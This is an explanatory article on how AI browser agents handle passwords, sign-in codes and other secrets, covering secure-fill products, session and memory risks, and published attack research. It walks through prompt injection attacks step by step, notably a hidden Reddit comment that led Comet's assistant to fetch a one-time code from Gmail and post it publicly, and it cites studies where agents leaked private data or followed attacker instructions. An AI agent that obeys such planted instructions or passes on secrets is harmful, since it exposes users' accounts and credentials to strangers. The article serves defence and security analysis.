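A developer who uses Browser Use decides once, in code, what the agent may have, while Phi Browser, which runs on the Mac, asks the user each time. Phinomenon's *Agent Password Manager* describes a feature that connects agents in Phi to Bitwarden, an open-source password manager, and sorts their requests into three levels.

| Level | What the agent gets | Example |
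|---|---|---|
| Autofill only | News that the fill happened, but no username or password | Signing in to an airline |
| Command use | The value, for a command that it runs | Connecting to a database |
| Full access | The saved item itself | Reading a secure note |

The first level is a form of secure fill, with the same check on the website. Phi also keeps the password masked even if someone clicks the button to reveal it, which removes one way a password can get into a screenshot.

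Command use is for the many programs that have no sign-in page to fill. A database tool, for example, may need its password in the settings that the agent passes to it. The agent's software removes the value from the command's output, much as Browser Use does, but Phinomenon says that "Phi cannot stop the agent from keeping the value." At the third level, it doesn't try to prevent this, and warns that the agent may record the item in its context.

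On this scale, a password in Browser Use 1.0 is closer to command use than to autofill, because the model's code can get the value even though the model normally sees only the name. To get the protection of Phi's first level, a developer would need to have a separate program hold and enter the password, and to prevent the model's code from reaching that program or reading the page during the fill.

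Phi's prompt shows the agent's name, the site or item, and the agent's stated reason. The user can approve a request once, for ten minutes or permanently, and an unanswered request expires after 60 seconds. Approving autofill never lets the agent read the password, so a careless permanent approval for autofill does less damage than one for full access. Another setting lets every agent use every saved login without asking, and Phinomenon tells users to leave it off unless they fully understand the risk.

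Phi never releases two-factor codes, so the user has to type them. Browser Use can enter these codes automatically. This suits an agent that runs at night, but it puts the password and the means of producing the code in the same table. Phinomenon objects to storing them together because one approval would then cover both factors. Phi's rule may not protect recovery codes saved in a secure note, since an agent can request notes at the full-access level.

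### Votte's vault and other toolkits

Other toolkits use much the same method under different names. Votte's *Secrets Vault* describes a store of passwords that sits between the model and the browser. The model fills in a form with dummy credentials, which the software replaces with the real ones when it detects an attempt to use a secret. Anchor Browser also inserts secrets as they are typed and can restrict them to certain sites. Stagehand, a rival toolkit, tells developers who switch from Browser Use to move their table of secrets into its own "variables".

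Votte claims that the model never sees the real credentials. Its description of the replacement supports this up to the moment of typing, but doesn't explain what happens if the page then displays the password or the model receives a screenshot. Detecting that the model intends to sign in may also be less reliable than waiting for an explicit command. If the software missed a sign-in, the website would presumably receive the dummy password and reject it, without exposing the real one. A false detection could be worse, because the software might type the real password into an ordinary text field, where the next screenshot would show it.

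## What ChatGPT's agents can read after they sign in

OpenAI has built its own form of secure fill into ChatGPT, so users don't need a password manager or a toolkit to get it. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, has a cloud browser. It runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. When it launched in July 2026, the browser could open only public pages, and the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* stated that a task would stop if a site required sign-in. OpenAI added sign-in for Plus and Pro subscribers on 25 August. On 29 September it launched dots, which OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes as always-on agents that each have their own computer.

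OpenAI says that the model doesn't see the password in either product. But an agent that has signed in can read whatever the account displays, and the cloud browser may stay signed in for later tasks.

### Signing in through the cloud browser

When ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page in the cloud browser, it stops and shows a secure form where the user enters the password. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a second model first checks the request and where the credentials will go for signs of phishing. The user can also look at the website's address, a preview of the form and the live page.

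This check is less rigid than 1Password's comparison of addresses because it relies on a model's judgement and the user's attention. A good copy of a sign-in page might fool both the model and the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention support for password managers, but don't explain how a manager recognises the website when the form appears inside ChatGPT. If the user has to copy the password by hand, the manager's check of the website doesn't protect against a lookalike.

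The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that ChatGPT doesn't store them and that "the username and password entered there are not visible to the model". The model can probably still see the username on many sites after sign-in, since they show the user's name or email address on every page.

In two situations, it is less clear whether the model can see a password. If ChatGPT gets stuck, the user can take control of the cloud browser from a phone or computer and might type a password directly into a web page. OpenAI doesn't extend its promise about the secure form to these takeovers. The ChatGPT desktop app also has its own browser, in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells people to enter credentials only in that browser and never in the chat, but doesn't promise that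 the model can't see them there. In both cases, it would be wise not to click the button that reveals the password.

OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how it stops the model from reading the cloud browser's page during a sign-in, or what happens to the password if the sign-in fails. No independent test of the form seems to be public. As with Browserbase, the password is briefly in a web page on a computer that the user can't inspect.

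### Saved passwords in Atlas and dots

Agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's earlier web browser, was more restricted. It reportedly had no access to saved passwords, though it could work in accounts where the user was already signed in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a guide to the browser's data controls, doesn't confirm the rule about passwords, but it mentions logged-in and logged-out modes for the agent. Under such a rule, the user has to sign in to each account before the agent can use it.

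Dots can sign in with saved passwords. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports OpenAI's statement that this doesn't expose the passwords to the model. Saved passwords suit an agent that works through the night, when nobody is there to fill in a form. However, they have to be stored somewhere, whereas the cloud browser's form passes the password on without storing it. One possible store is 1Password's service for agents, which supports dots.

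OpenAI protects payment cards more fully than passwords. ChatGPT Wallet, which it introduced for dots in November, gives the shop a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card number. The user approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. Secure fill can't do the same for a password, because the website has to receive the real one. Wallet also can't hide a card number in an old email.

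### What a session gives without the password

OpenAI says that after a sign-in in the cloud browser, the session "will persist for future tasks until it expires". It doesn't say how long a session lasts because each website decides that. A bank may end a session after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep one open for months.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the session cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The agent can then do anything the site lets a signed-in customer do. At a shop, this can include paying with a saved card, which doesn't require seeing the card number. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* notes that dots can make approved purchases this way. OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before payments and other actions with serious consequences,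 but this limit comes from ChatGPT, not the website.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the cloud browser as separate from the tabs, cookies and passwords on the user's computer. A malicious page in the cloud browser therefore can't get the agent into the user's bank account unless the user has also signed in to the bank there. But signed-in sessions can accumulate. Someone who uses the feature weekly may be signed in to a dozen accounts by the end of the year, most of them for tasks finished long ago.

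OpenAI lets the user open the cloud browser from another device. An intruder in the user's ChatGPT account could presumably do the same and find websites already signed in, so the user's accounts on those sites are only as safe as the ChatGPT account. In September OpenAI added a security history that lists sign-ins to the ChatGPT account with their time, location and device, which gives the user some chance of noticing an intruder.

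Hiding the password still helps, because a stolen password can do more damage than a signed-in session, and for longer. The user can end a session by clearing the site's data in the cloud browser's settings. Notebookcheck says that users can't sign the agent out from the website, but many websites have a button that signs out every device, which should normally end the cloud browser's session too. A leaked password keeps working until someone changes it, and the user may not know that it has leaked.

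Many sites also ask for the password again before they change the email address, the password or the account that receives payments. An agent that is signed in but doesn't have the password can't make these changes, so an attacker who has manipulated it can't easily lock the user out. But some sites don't ask, and others accept a code sent by email, which an agent with access to the mailbox could read.

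If Ana used the same password for her airline, her email and a clothes shop, anyone who learned it could try it on all three accounts, while the airline's session cookie works only at the airline. A session in her email account could also give access to her other accounts, because their password reset links arrive there.

Hiding the password from the agent does a good deal to prevent account takeover but much less to limit what the agent can read, since few sites ask for the password again before showing a page.

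### Secrets on signed-in pages

Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT Work to find out why last month's bill from an online mapping service was so high. He signs in through the secure form, and ChatGPT opens the billing page and then the project settings, where the usage figures are. That page also displays the project's API key in full. The key enters the model's context along with the figures, even though the sign-in worked as intended and the agent opened only pages it needed.

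The key may be more useful to an attacker than the session. It works from any computer, usually without a second factor, and keeps working after the developer has cleared the cloud browser's cookies. To disable it, he would have to realise that ChatGPT had read it and then revoke it at the mapping service. Many services reduce this risk by showing the full key only when the customer creates it, and just the last few characters afterwards. ChatGPT would then see the full key only if the developer asked it to create one, which he plausibly might.

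Recovery codes are similar. If Ana asks an agent to turn on two-step sign-in for her airline account, the site will probably show a barcode containing the seed, then a list of recovery codes. An agent that completes these steps has read everything it would need to pass the second check in future. The codes don't normally open the account without the password, but the password is in the email to her brother. Setup is riskier than viewing the codes later, because sites often ask for the password before they show an existing list, so Ana would do better to set up two-step sign-in herself.

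A shared note has even less protection. A family might keep one page in an online notes service with the alarm code, the Wi-Fi password and the login for a streaming account. The service treats all of this as ordinary text, so it doesn't hide the passwords behind dots or ask for another sign-in. If Ana sends ChatGPT to that page for the plumber's phone number, the model also reads the rest of the page, including lines written by relatives who never agreed to let an agent read them.

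OpenAI's controls don't distinguish well between these pages and harmless ones. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website in the cloud browser, and the user can allow or block individual sites. But the developer can't allow the billing page and block the project settings, because both belong to the same website. The confirmation before serious actions doesn't help either, since it covers actions such as bookings and payments. Atlas users have finer control because they can hide specific pages from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ChatGPT then leaves those pages out of both chats and browser memories. OpenAI doesn't list a comparable setting for the cloud browser.

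Sometimes the website offers a better way to limit what the agent can read. If the mapping service lets the developer create a second user who can see bills and usage but not keys, he can sign the agent in as that user. OpenAI recommends using a connected app instead of the browser where one supports the task, and this could also help if the app returns only the invoice. The advice is less reassuring for a mailbox, because a connector that can search all of someone's mail can reach far more than a single web page contains.

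### What dots read when nobody has asked

A dot gets much of its information through connectors, which OpenAI calls plugins. More than 4,000 apps are available, and OpenAI keeps adding sources that are likely to contain secrets, including Slack, OneNote and, since 27 October, iCloud Mail. On recent Macs, a plugin in the ChatGPT desktop app can read and search the user's text messages, where many sign-in codes arrive. Users can also text their dot, but OpenAI says this doesn't let the dot see any other conversations.

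Search Engine Journal, which examined OpenAI's help pages for dots soon after the launch, reports that dots share plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Someone who connected Gmail in spring to find one receipt may therefore have given a dot access to the same mailbox in autumn without thinking about it. It is worth reviewing the list of connected apps before creating a dot.

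ChatGPT's agents can read some content without a new prompt. Users can schedule regular checks, and ChatGPT Work can start a task whenever a Gmail message arrives. A task triggered by a new message could find a sign-in code while it is still valid, whereas an agent searching old mail will mostly find expired codes.

Dots also do what OpenAI calls proactive research, looking for useful updates before the user asks for anything. During this research, a dot can "read information from permitted connected sources and save private notes", according to the help page that Search Engine Journal quotes. Its research tools can't directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can set rules for what a dot may do on its own, but they can't remove these restrictions.

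The restrictions are useful. If a dot finds an email with malicious instructions during the night, its research tools give it no direct way to forward the inbox to an attacker. The tools also can't operate a browser, so the dot won't open the developer's settings page until it has a task that leads there. The next section describes an attack in which an agent could read a mailbox and operate a browser.

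Read-only tools can still expose a secret. The email to Ana's brother could enter the model's context on a night when she had asked for nothing. Narrowing the search in advance is also difficult, because the dot has to read material to determine whether it is useful. Engadget repeats OpenAI's example of a tester who hadn't invoiced a publication for an article. The dot identified the missing invoice, drew it up and, with the tester's approval, sent it. Nobody had told it to look for unpaid work, so it must have had access to a fair amount of the tester's material.

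Tom's Guide suggests telling a dot not to collect or remember sensitive information unnecessarily, but adds that such an instruction doesn't restrict the dot's access. The model has to read a password before it can recognise it as sensitive, so the password enters the dot's context even if the instruction keeps it out of the dot's notes.

### What remains after the user disconnects an app

A dot builds its own memory from what it reads. If the user disconnects an app, the dot can't fetch anything new through that connection, but it keeps what it has already saved, because its notes are separate copies that OpenAI holds.

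More generally, OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete chats, saved files or memories, and that turning Memory off doesn't disconnect the app. A user who wants to remove both the access and the copies has to remove each separately. The copies may be incomplete, since OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory doesn't retain every detail, and some sensitive sources and app calls prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories.

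It is hard to say how often a dot would save a password. A model that looks through an inbox for useful updates has little reason to save one. It might do so if the user had once asked for the Wi-Fi password and seemed likely to need it again, or if the password was part of a longer passage that it saved. Search Engine Journal reported that users could neither view nor edit a dot's individual memories, so they couldn't check whether it had saved a password. When OpenAI later extended dots to Plus subscribers, Tom's Guide found that users still couldn't delete individual memories.

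The remaining option is to reset the dot, which deletes its conversations, saved memories and scheduled tasks. That is a lot to lose to remove one line of text, particularly if the user isn't sure the line is there. A reset may also miss some copies. Dots can hand work to ChatGPT Work or Codex, and Tom's Guide warns that pausing a dot may not stop those tasks, so it would be sensible to check them separately. If the dot has texted the secret to the user, the phone also has a copy, and the message will have gone through Linq, the outside company that carries texts for dots.

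OpenAI designed the memory in Atlas more carefully, according to its own description. Browser memories are optional, and users can view them and archive any they don't want ChatGPT to use. Atlas normally sends web content to OpenAI's servers to be summarised, but users with a recent version of macOS can have this done on their own computer. OpenAI says it deletes the page content immediately afterwards and the summaries within seven days. It also applies filters meant to keep out "online credentials" and "account recovery content", which would cover most of the secrets in this section. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a similar promise about what dots save.

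Someone who suspects that a dot has kept a password can change the password, which makes the dot's copy useless.

### OpenAI's wording on secrets in messages and files

OpenAI doesn't appear to say anywhere that ChatGPT or a dot masks passwords, codes or keys in emails and documents before the model reads them. It may have an undisclosed filter, but users can't rely on one the company hasn't described. OpenAI's published statements about secrets cover narrower situations.

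| OpenAI's measure | What it covers | Could the model still read a password in an email? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sign-in form | The username and password that the user types there | Yes |
| Advice never to paste passwords or codes into the chat | What the user writes to ChatGPT | Yes |
| Filters for Atlas browser memories | What Atlas remembers from web pages | Yes, if the email is open in Atlas and visible to ChatGPT |
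| Redaction in shared Codex chats | Copies of a chat that the user shares by link | Yes, because it applies only to the shared copy |
| Label exclusions for Outlook | Company emails with certain sensitivity labels | Not through the Outlook app, if the email has an excluded label |

The redaction in Codex comes closest to the filter that would be needed. When a user shares a read-only copy of a Codex chat, OpenAI removes what it calls "known secret patterns". This probably works best for API keys, many of which begin with a recognisable prefix, and less well for a password such as Tern/48Quay, which could be mistaken for a part number. OpenAI tells users to review the copy because images and other sensitive content may remain. OpenAI therefore has software that can recognise some secrets in text, but running it on search results from a mailbox would be harder, since a false match could hide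 the order number the user asked for.

The label exclusions are the only measure in the table that could keep an email away from the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced them on 16 October, among other content controls for companies that use ChatGPT with Outlook, Google Drive and Microsoft Teams. A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" that an employee or the company's software attaches to a message. The label applies to the whole email, so the company doesn't need software that can find the password inside. But the exclusion works only if the email has a label. A colleague who emails the password for the meeting-room screen may not bother to add one, and a sign-in code from an outside website will probably arrive without one.

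Ana has no such setting for her private mail. She can only choose which mailboxes to connect, and ChatGPT can search any mailbox she connects. She could open a second mailbox for travel and connect only that one, which would at least keep the old email to her brother out of reach. But the airline would probably send its sign-in codes to the new address along with her bookings. To avoid this, she would have to leave the airline account on her old address and forward each booking confirmation herself.

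## How a sign-in code was taken from an inbox through the Comet browser

An agent that can operate a browser and read a mailbox can request a sign-in code from a website and then read it in the mail. In July 2025, Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser company Brave, found that a stranger could make an agent do this. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a test of Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can open pages and act in the user's accounts. In the demonstration, the user asked only for a summary of a web page, and the attacker got a sign-in code for the user's Perplexity account.

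### From a page summary to the mailbox

The page was a post on the discussion site Reddit. Below it stood a comment with hidden instructions for the assistant, a prompt injection that the user had no reason to notice. When the user clicked Comet's button for a summary, the attack ran as follows:

1. Comet sent part of the page, including the comment, to its language model without separating it from the user's request.
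2. Following the comment, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
3. It began a new sign-in with that address, and Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
5. It posted the email address and the code on Reddit as a reply to the comment.

The user did nothing after the first click. The code was exposed at step 4, when it entered the model's context, and disclosed at step 5. No password was involved, so a password manager would have had nothing to protect.

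Browsers normally stop a page on one website from reading a page on another. This rule, the same-origin policy, ordinarily prevents anyone from using a Reddit comment to read someone else's Gmail. It doesn't restrict Comet's assistant, which opens Gmail as the user would, in the user's own session. The attacker therefore only needed to be able to post a comment and didn't need control over Reddit, Gmail or Perplexity.

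Chaikin and Sahib showed that the attack was possible in a product people were using. They don't report how often it worked or mention any real victims.

### What Brave and Perplexity did about it

Perplexity doesn't seem to have published its own account of the flaw, so the timeline of the fix comes from Brave. Brave is building a rival assistant, Leo, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise Comet's faults, but its timeline is specific. Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix two days later. A retest on 28 July showed the fix was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and Brave published its findings a week later. After further tests, Brave added a note that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated the kind of attack described here".

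A fix for prompt injection may stop one set of instructions and still let through another with the same purpose, so a successful retest proves less than it would for an ordinary software bug.

Chaikin and Sahib propose four changes. Browsers should keep the user's request separate from web page text and treat the page text as untrusted. Separate software should check whether each action the model proposes fits the request. The user should have to confirm sensitive steps, such as sending an email. Browsers should also make agent browsing a distinct mode, so that asking for a summary doesn't give the agent access to every signed-in account.

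A check of the assistant's actions might well have caught the Comet attack, because summarising a Reddit post doesn't require opening Gmail. The check would be less reliable if the user had asked the agent to sort the mail, since reading a new message would then look like part of the task. Separating the accounts is more dependable, because an assistant that can't open the mailbox can't read codes there, even if it follows every instruction an attacker gives it. Anthropic similarly recommends that people who use Claude in Chrome do so in a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. Anthropic also screens incoming content for injections and checks each action before Claude carries it out.

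The problem has since recurred, in Comet and elsewhere. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reported another Comet flaw, in which the assistant followed text in an image that was too faint for a person to notice, and called prompt injection a "systemic challenge" for AI browsers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits found four ways to take private data from Gmail through Comet, again when the user asked for a page summary.

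Researchers from Zenity presented the closest parallel to Brave's demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, they took control of Anthropic's Claude browser extension and could sign in to accounts with a second factor by waiting for the codes to arrive by email. Of the five companies whose browser agents Zenity tested, only Google patched every flaw Zenity reported to it. The others said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing.

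### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Ana can make the password in her old email useless by changing it. Codes and reset links are harder to deal with because a stranger can make a website send one. If an attacker enters Ana's address in her airline's "forgot password" form, a link arrives in her inbox within seconds. Normally this doesn't help him, since he can't read her mail. But if he can steer an agent that reads it for her, he can get the link and use it to enter her account. Deleting old messages doesn't prevent this, because the airline sends the link only when he requests it.

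How much access the mailbox gives depends on how each website lets people in.

| What the website asks for | What someone who can read the mailbox can do |
|---|---|
| An emailed code and no password | Sign in, if they know the email address |
| A password | Set a new password through a reset link |
| A password and an emailed code | Set a new password, then read the code |
| A password and an app-generated code | Set a new password, but not sign in, unless the site also accepts a code by email |
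| A passkey | Nothing, unless the site lets users recover the account by email |

Ana's airline asks for a password and then an emailed code. If the airline also resets passwords by email, an intruder needs access only to her inbox to pass both checks. An authenticator app or a passkey helps most when the site has no easier way in for people who lose their phone, but many sites do have one, often through email.

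Secure fill and placeholders don't prevent this. Even if 1Password hid all of Ana's saved passwords from her agent, an attacker who controlled the agent could still replace them one by one. Software could remove codes and reset links from messages before the model reads them, as Meta does for its Muse assistant.

Quick expiry gives little protection against an agent that can request a code and read it within the same minute. Ana might notice a code she hadn't asked for, but people who let an agent handle their mail probably check their inbox less often, and the agent may mark the message as read.

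### How a secret leaves an agent

In the Comet attack, the assistant had to do more than read the code. It also had to put the code where the attacker could see it. A secret in an agent's context can get out in at least five ways:

- The agent quotes it in a reply, which the user may then forward.
- The agent sends it in a message, such as an email, a text or a post in a workplace chat.
- The agent types it into a form on a web page. A form can be a fake sign-in page, a support request or, as with Comet, a box for public comments.
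- The agent opens a web address that contains it. The server at that address receives the whole address and can record it, even if the page itself is blank.
- The agent's software writes it to a log, where developers, administrators or an intruder may find it later.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which describes a vault product from the company Corvic, adds messages between agents.

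Logs can also carry secrets the other way, into the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that give an agent instructions and code for particular tasks. Debug logging, in which a program prints details to help developers find errors, accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found. Many agents feed whatever a program prints back to the model, so a line added to check a connection can expose an API key to the model.

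The user can see the agent's reply but may never see the other routes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which participants had to make an agent do something harmful without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, so a user who reads every answer carefully could still miss a theft.

### OpenAI's check on web addresses

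A web address is perhaps the easiest of the five routes to overlook, because an agent may open one merely to load an image, and the screen doesn't show the user what the address contained. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested this route with a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. The agent read web pages with hidden instructions to contact an attacker's server, and it contacted the server in about 88% of 480 runs. It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages, which makes it clear that the instructions caused the requests. The model is far weaker than those in current products, so the rate doesn't carry over to them.

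OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a safeguard for ChatGPT. OpenAI considered letting its agents open only well-known websites, but a trusted site may redirect the visitor to another, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. The attack in *Silent Egress* worked about as often when the link first redirected through other addresses, which supports the concern about redirects.

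OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation. It keeps an index of addresses its software has found on the public web, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. If the address the agent wants to open is in the index, the agent can load it automatically. If it isn't, the agent has to try another site, or the user gets a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation.

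Suppose a malicious page contains an instruction for ChatGPT to open an address ending in the six digits from Ana's latest email. Even if the index includes thousands of pages from the attacker's site, this address is very unlikely to have been public before Ana received her code, so the check would stop the request or at least show it to her. The check should also stop an agent from silently opening a password reset link, because each link is unique to one user.

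The check doesn't cover the other routes, such as a message the agent sends through Gmail or a form it fills in on a site the user trusts. In Brave's demonstration, the code left through a comment on a Reddit page whose address was public and harmless. OpenAI says the safeguard prevents quiet leaks through the address itself but doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Users can also dismiss the warning, and are more likely to if the attacker's page has given a good reason for the link.

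### What agents did with private data in experiments

Agents sometimes pass on private information even when nobody is attacking them. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion site and a site for software developers. For each task, the agent received a chat, email thread or note that contained both the details it needed and private facts it didn't need. In one example, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. Anything the agent typed that included the irrelevant private fact counted as a leak.

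GPT-4o leaked private data in 36% of tasks, GPT-4o mini in 46% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 10%. The agents leaked most when they had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a new discussion post, but in only one of the 26 tasks that involved adding a product to a wish list. Instructions to leave out private data, together with worked examples, reduced the leak rates to between 6% and 18%, but the agents completed slightly fewer tasks.

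The private facts were mostly details such as an illness or an employer's name. One example is an API key, but the paper gives no separate rate for credentials. The results show that agents carry over details they don't need, but a model may well be less likely to carry over a password than a colleague's holiday.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing each private fact would be acceptable. They conclude that the answers greatly overstate how well models protect privacy in practice. However, their comparison seems to use the wrong scores for the agents, which match the paper's figures for completed tasks instead of its figures for privacy. With the privacy figures, the gap between answers and behaviour remains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, almost disappears for GPT-4 Turbo and reverses for the two Llama models. A model's answers are still a poor guide to how well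 it protects privacy, but they don't always overstate it.

A prompt injection experiment somewhat supports the idea that models protect passwords in particular. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, built a fictitious banking agent and ran it with six models on 16 tasks, such as paying a bill. Hidden instructions in the material the agent read told it to email some of the user's data to an attacker. The researchers used four versions of the instructions, and the results depended heavily on what each version requested.

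| What the attacker asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Account balance and address | Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 93% of cases and Llama 4 in 55% |
| Password only | Five of the six models never complied |
| Password and one other item | GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the password in 3 of 16 tasks and Llama 4 in 2; the other four never did |
| Password and two other items | Four of the six models gave up the password at least once |

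Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always obeyed the attacker when asked for a balance and an address, but never when asked for only the password. Its protection therefore came from caution about passwords rather than an ability to recognise an attack, and this caution weakened when the password was one item in a longer request. The test had only 16 tasks, so the exact percentages don't mean much, and all six models are now old.

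It is uncertain whether a model would be as careful with a sign-in code. Alizadeh and colleagues later extended the test to other sensitive data, including passport numbers, card numbers and answers to security questions, but not to one-time codes. A code is just six digits, and people legitimately ask agents to find one and type it in. In Brave's demonstration, Comet's assistant fetched the code as an ordinary step in a sign-in.

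Alizadeh and colleagues also tested defences with GPT-4o. On an enlarged set of 48 tasks, an injection detector reduced successful attacks from 11.4% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the share of normal tasks the agent completed from 81% to 48%. Limiting the agent to the tools that each task required reduced successful attacks to 1.0% without lowering the completion rate. On the original 16 tasks, though, the same limit cut the completion rate from 88% to 50%, so this defence depends on a good estimate of which tools a task requires.

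### When the request looks like a sign-in page

A newer study suggests that models can refuse to reveal a password in an email and still type it into a phishing page. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models login details for invented services and tested them with phishing pages. These pages contained ordinary login requests and no instructions to ignore the user.

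When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to sign in, the models sent private data to an unauthorised page in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of phishing cases. Agents that had submitted a login often continued to a second page and filled in identity and financial details as well.

These rates don't all involve lookalike sites. Ahmed and colleagues also count a page as unauthorised if it has the correct address but no encryption. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted data in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. Its overall rate of 31.2% therefore overstates how often fake addresses fooled it. It did overlook the missing encryption, as many people would.

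In a second test, the agent had the same login details, but the user asked it only to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email among ordinary messages. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 leaked the details in 1.8% of cases, while the small open model Qwen3.5 9B leaked them in 40.1%. Some of the improvement came from inaction, since Opus 4.8 failed to submit anything in 88.3% of cases where the email was genuine and the account did need attention.

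Secure fill would prevent many of these leaks, because the agent wouldn't have the passwords and the password manager would check the page's address against the saved one. Without a password manager, giving the agent the site's official address can help: GPT-5 mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4% when it received that address and an instruction to compare it with the page's. Neither measure would protect a code that the agent had just read in the inbox, since a password manager has no record of which website the code belongs to.

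### What the latest attack rates support

AI companies increasingly measure how often prompt injections succeed against their models. Most of these tests count any harmful action, such as deleting files or making a payment, and no company seems to publish a separate rate for stolen codes. The overall rates are still relevant because an attacker who wants a code usually has to get the agent to follow his instructions first.

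A model's attack success rate can vary widely between tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result of 13 models in the public competition, where participants made 272,000 attempts in all. The security firm Gray Swan tested it with stronger attacks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic tested the same model in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment.

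| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Public competition | 0.5% of attempts |
| Gray Swan, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan, up to 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, up to 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% of attacks |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% of attacks |

The Gray Swan results show that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed, and someone who can email a mailbox once can usually email it again. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time with ten attempts and about 99% of the time with 100. The measured rates are lower, particularly at 100 attempts, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks no matter how often they were repeated. But an attacker with 100 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

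How well an agent resists attack also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards on, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. A low attack success rate in a coding test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe in a browser.

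Newer models do much better in the published tests. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in Claude in Chrome. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model matched or beat Opus 5 in all of the document's prompt-injection tests, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but still recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most work, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*.

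These figures support the claim that a current Claude model with its safeguards on is much harder to hijack than Comet was in 2025, but they don't show that hijacking is now impossible. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample isn't random, because a company can only test attacks that it or its testers have thought of.

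Attackers can also refine an attack before using it. The security firm Guardio used the comments that Comet's assistant produced about a suspicious page to improve the page automatically until the assistant accepted it. This took less than four minutes, The Hacker News reports, and the finished page would work on anyone who used the same assistant. An average success rate over many attacks doesn't describe this risk well, because attackers can discard the failures and send out only the version that works.

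In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection rates for four kinds of agent work, including browsing. OpenAI reported a single score, for connectors and known attacks, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. The comparison doesn't include Perplexity. More independent results may come from Gray Swan, which has held its public competition repeatedly since late 2025. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, says the competition's scenarios include theft of private data, and describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

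An attack that rarely succeeds can still have many victims, because sending the same email to more people costs almost nothing. If an attack succeeded 0.08% of the time and reached 100,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 80 of those agents would follow the email's instructions.

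## How Meta's Muse stores passwords and filters codes out of email

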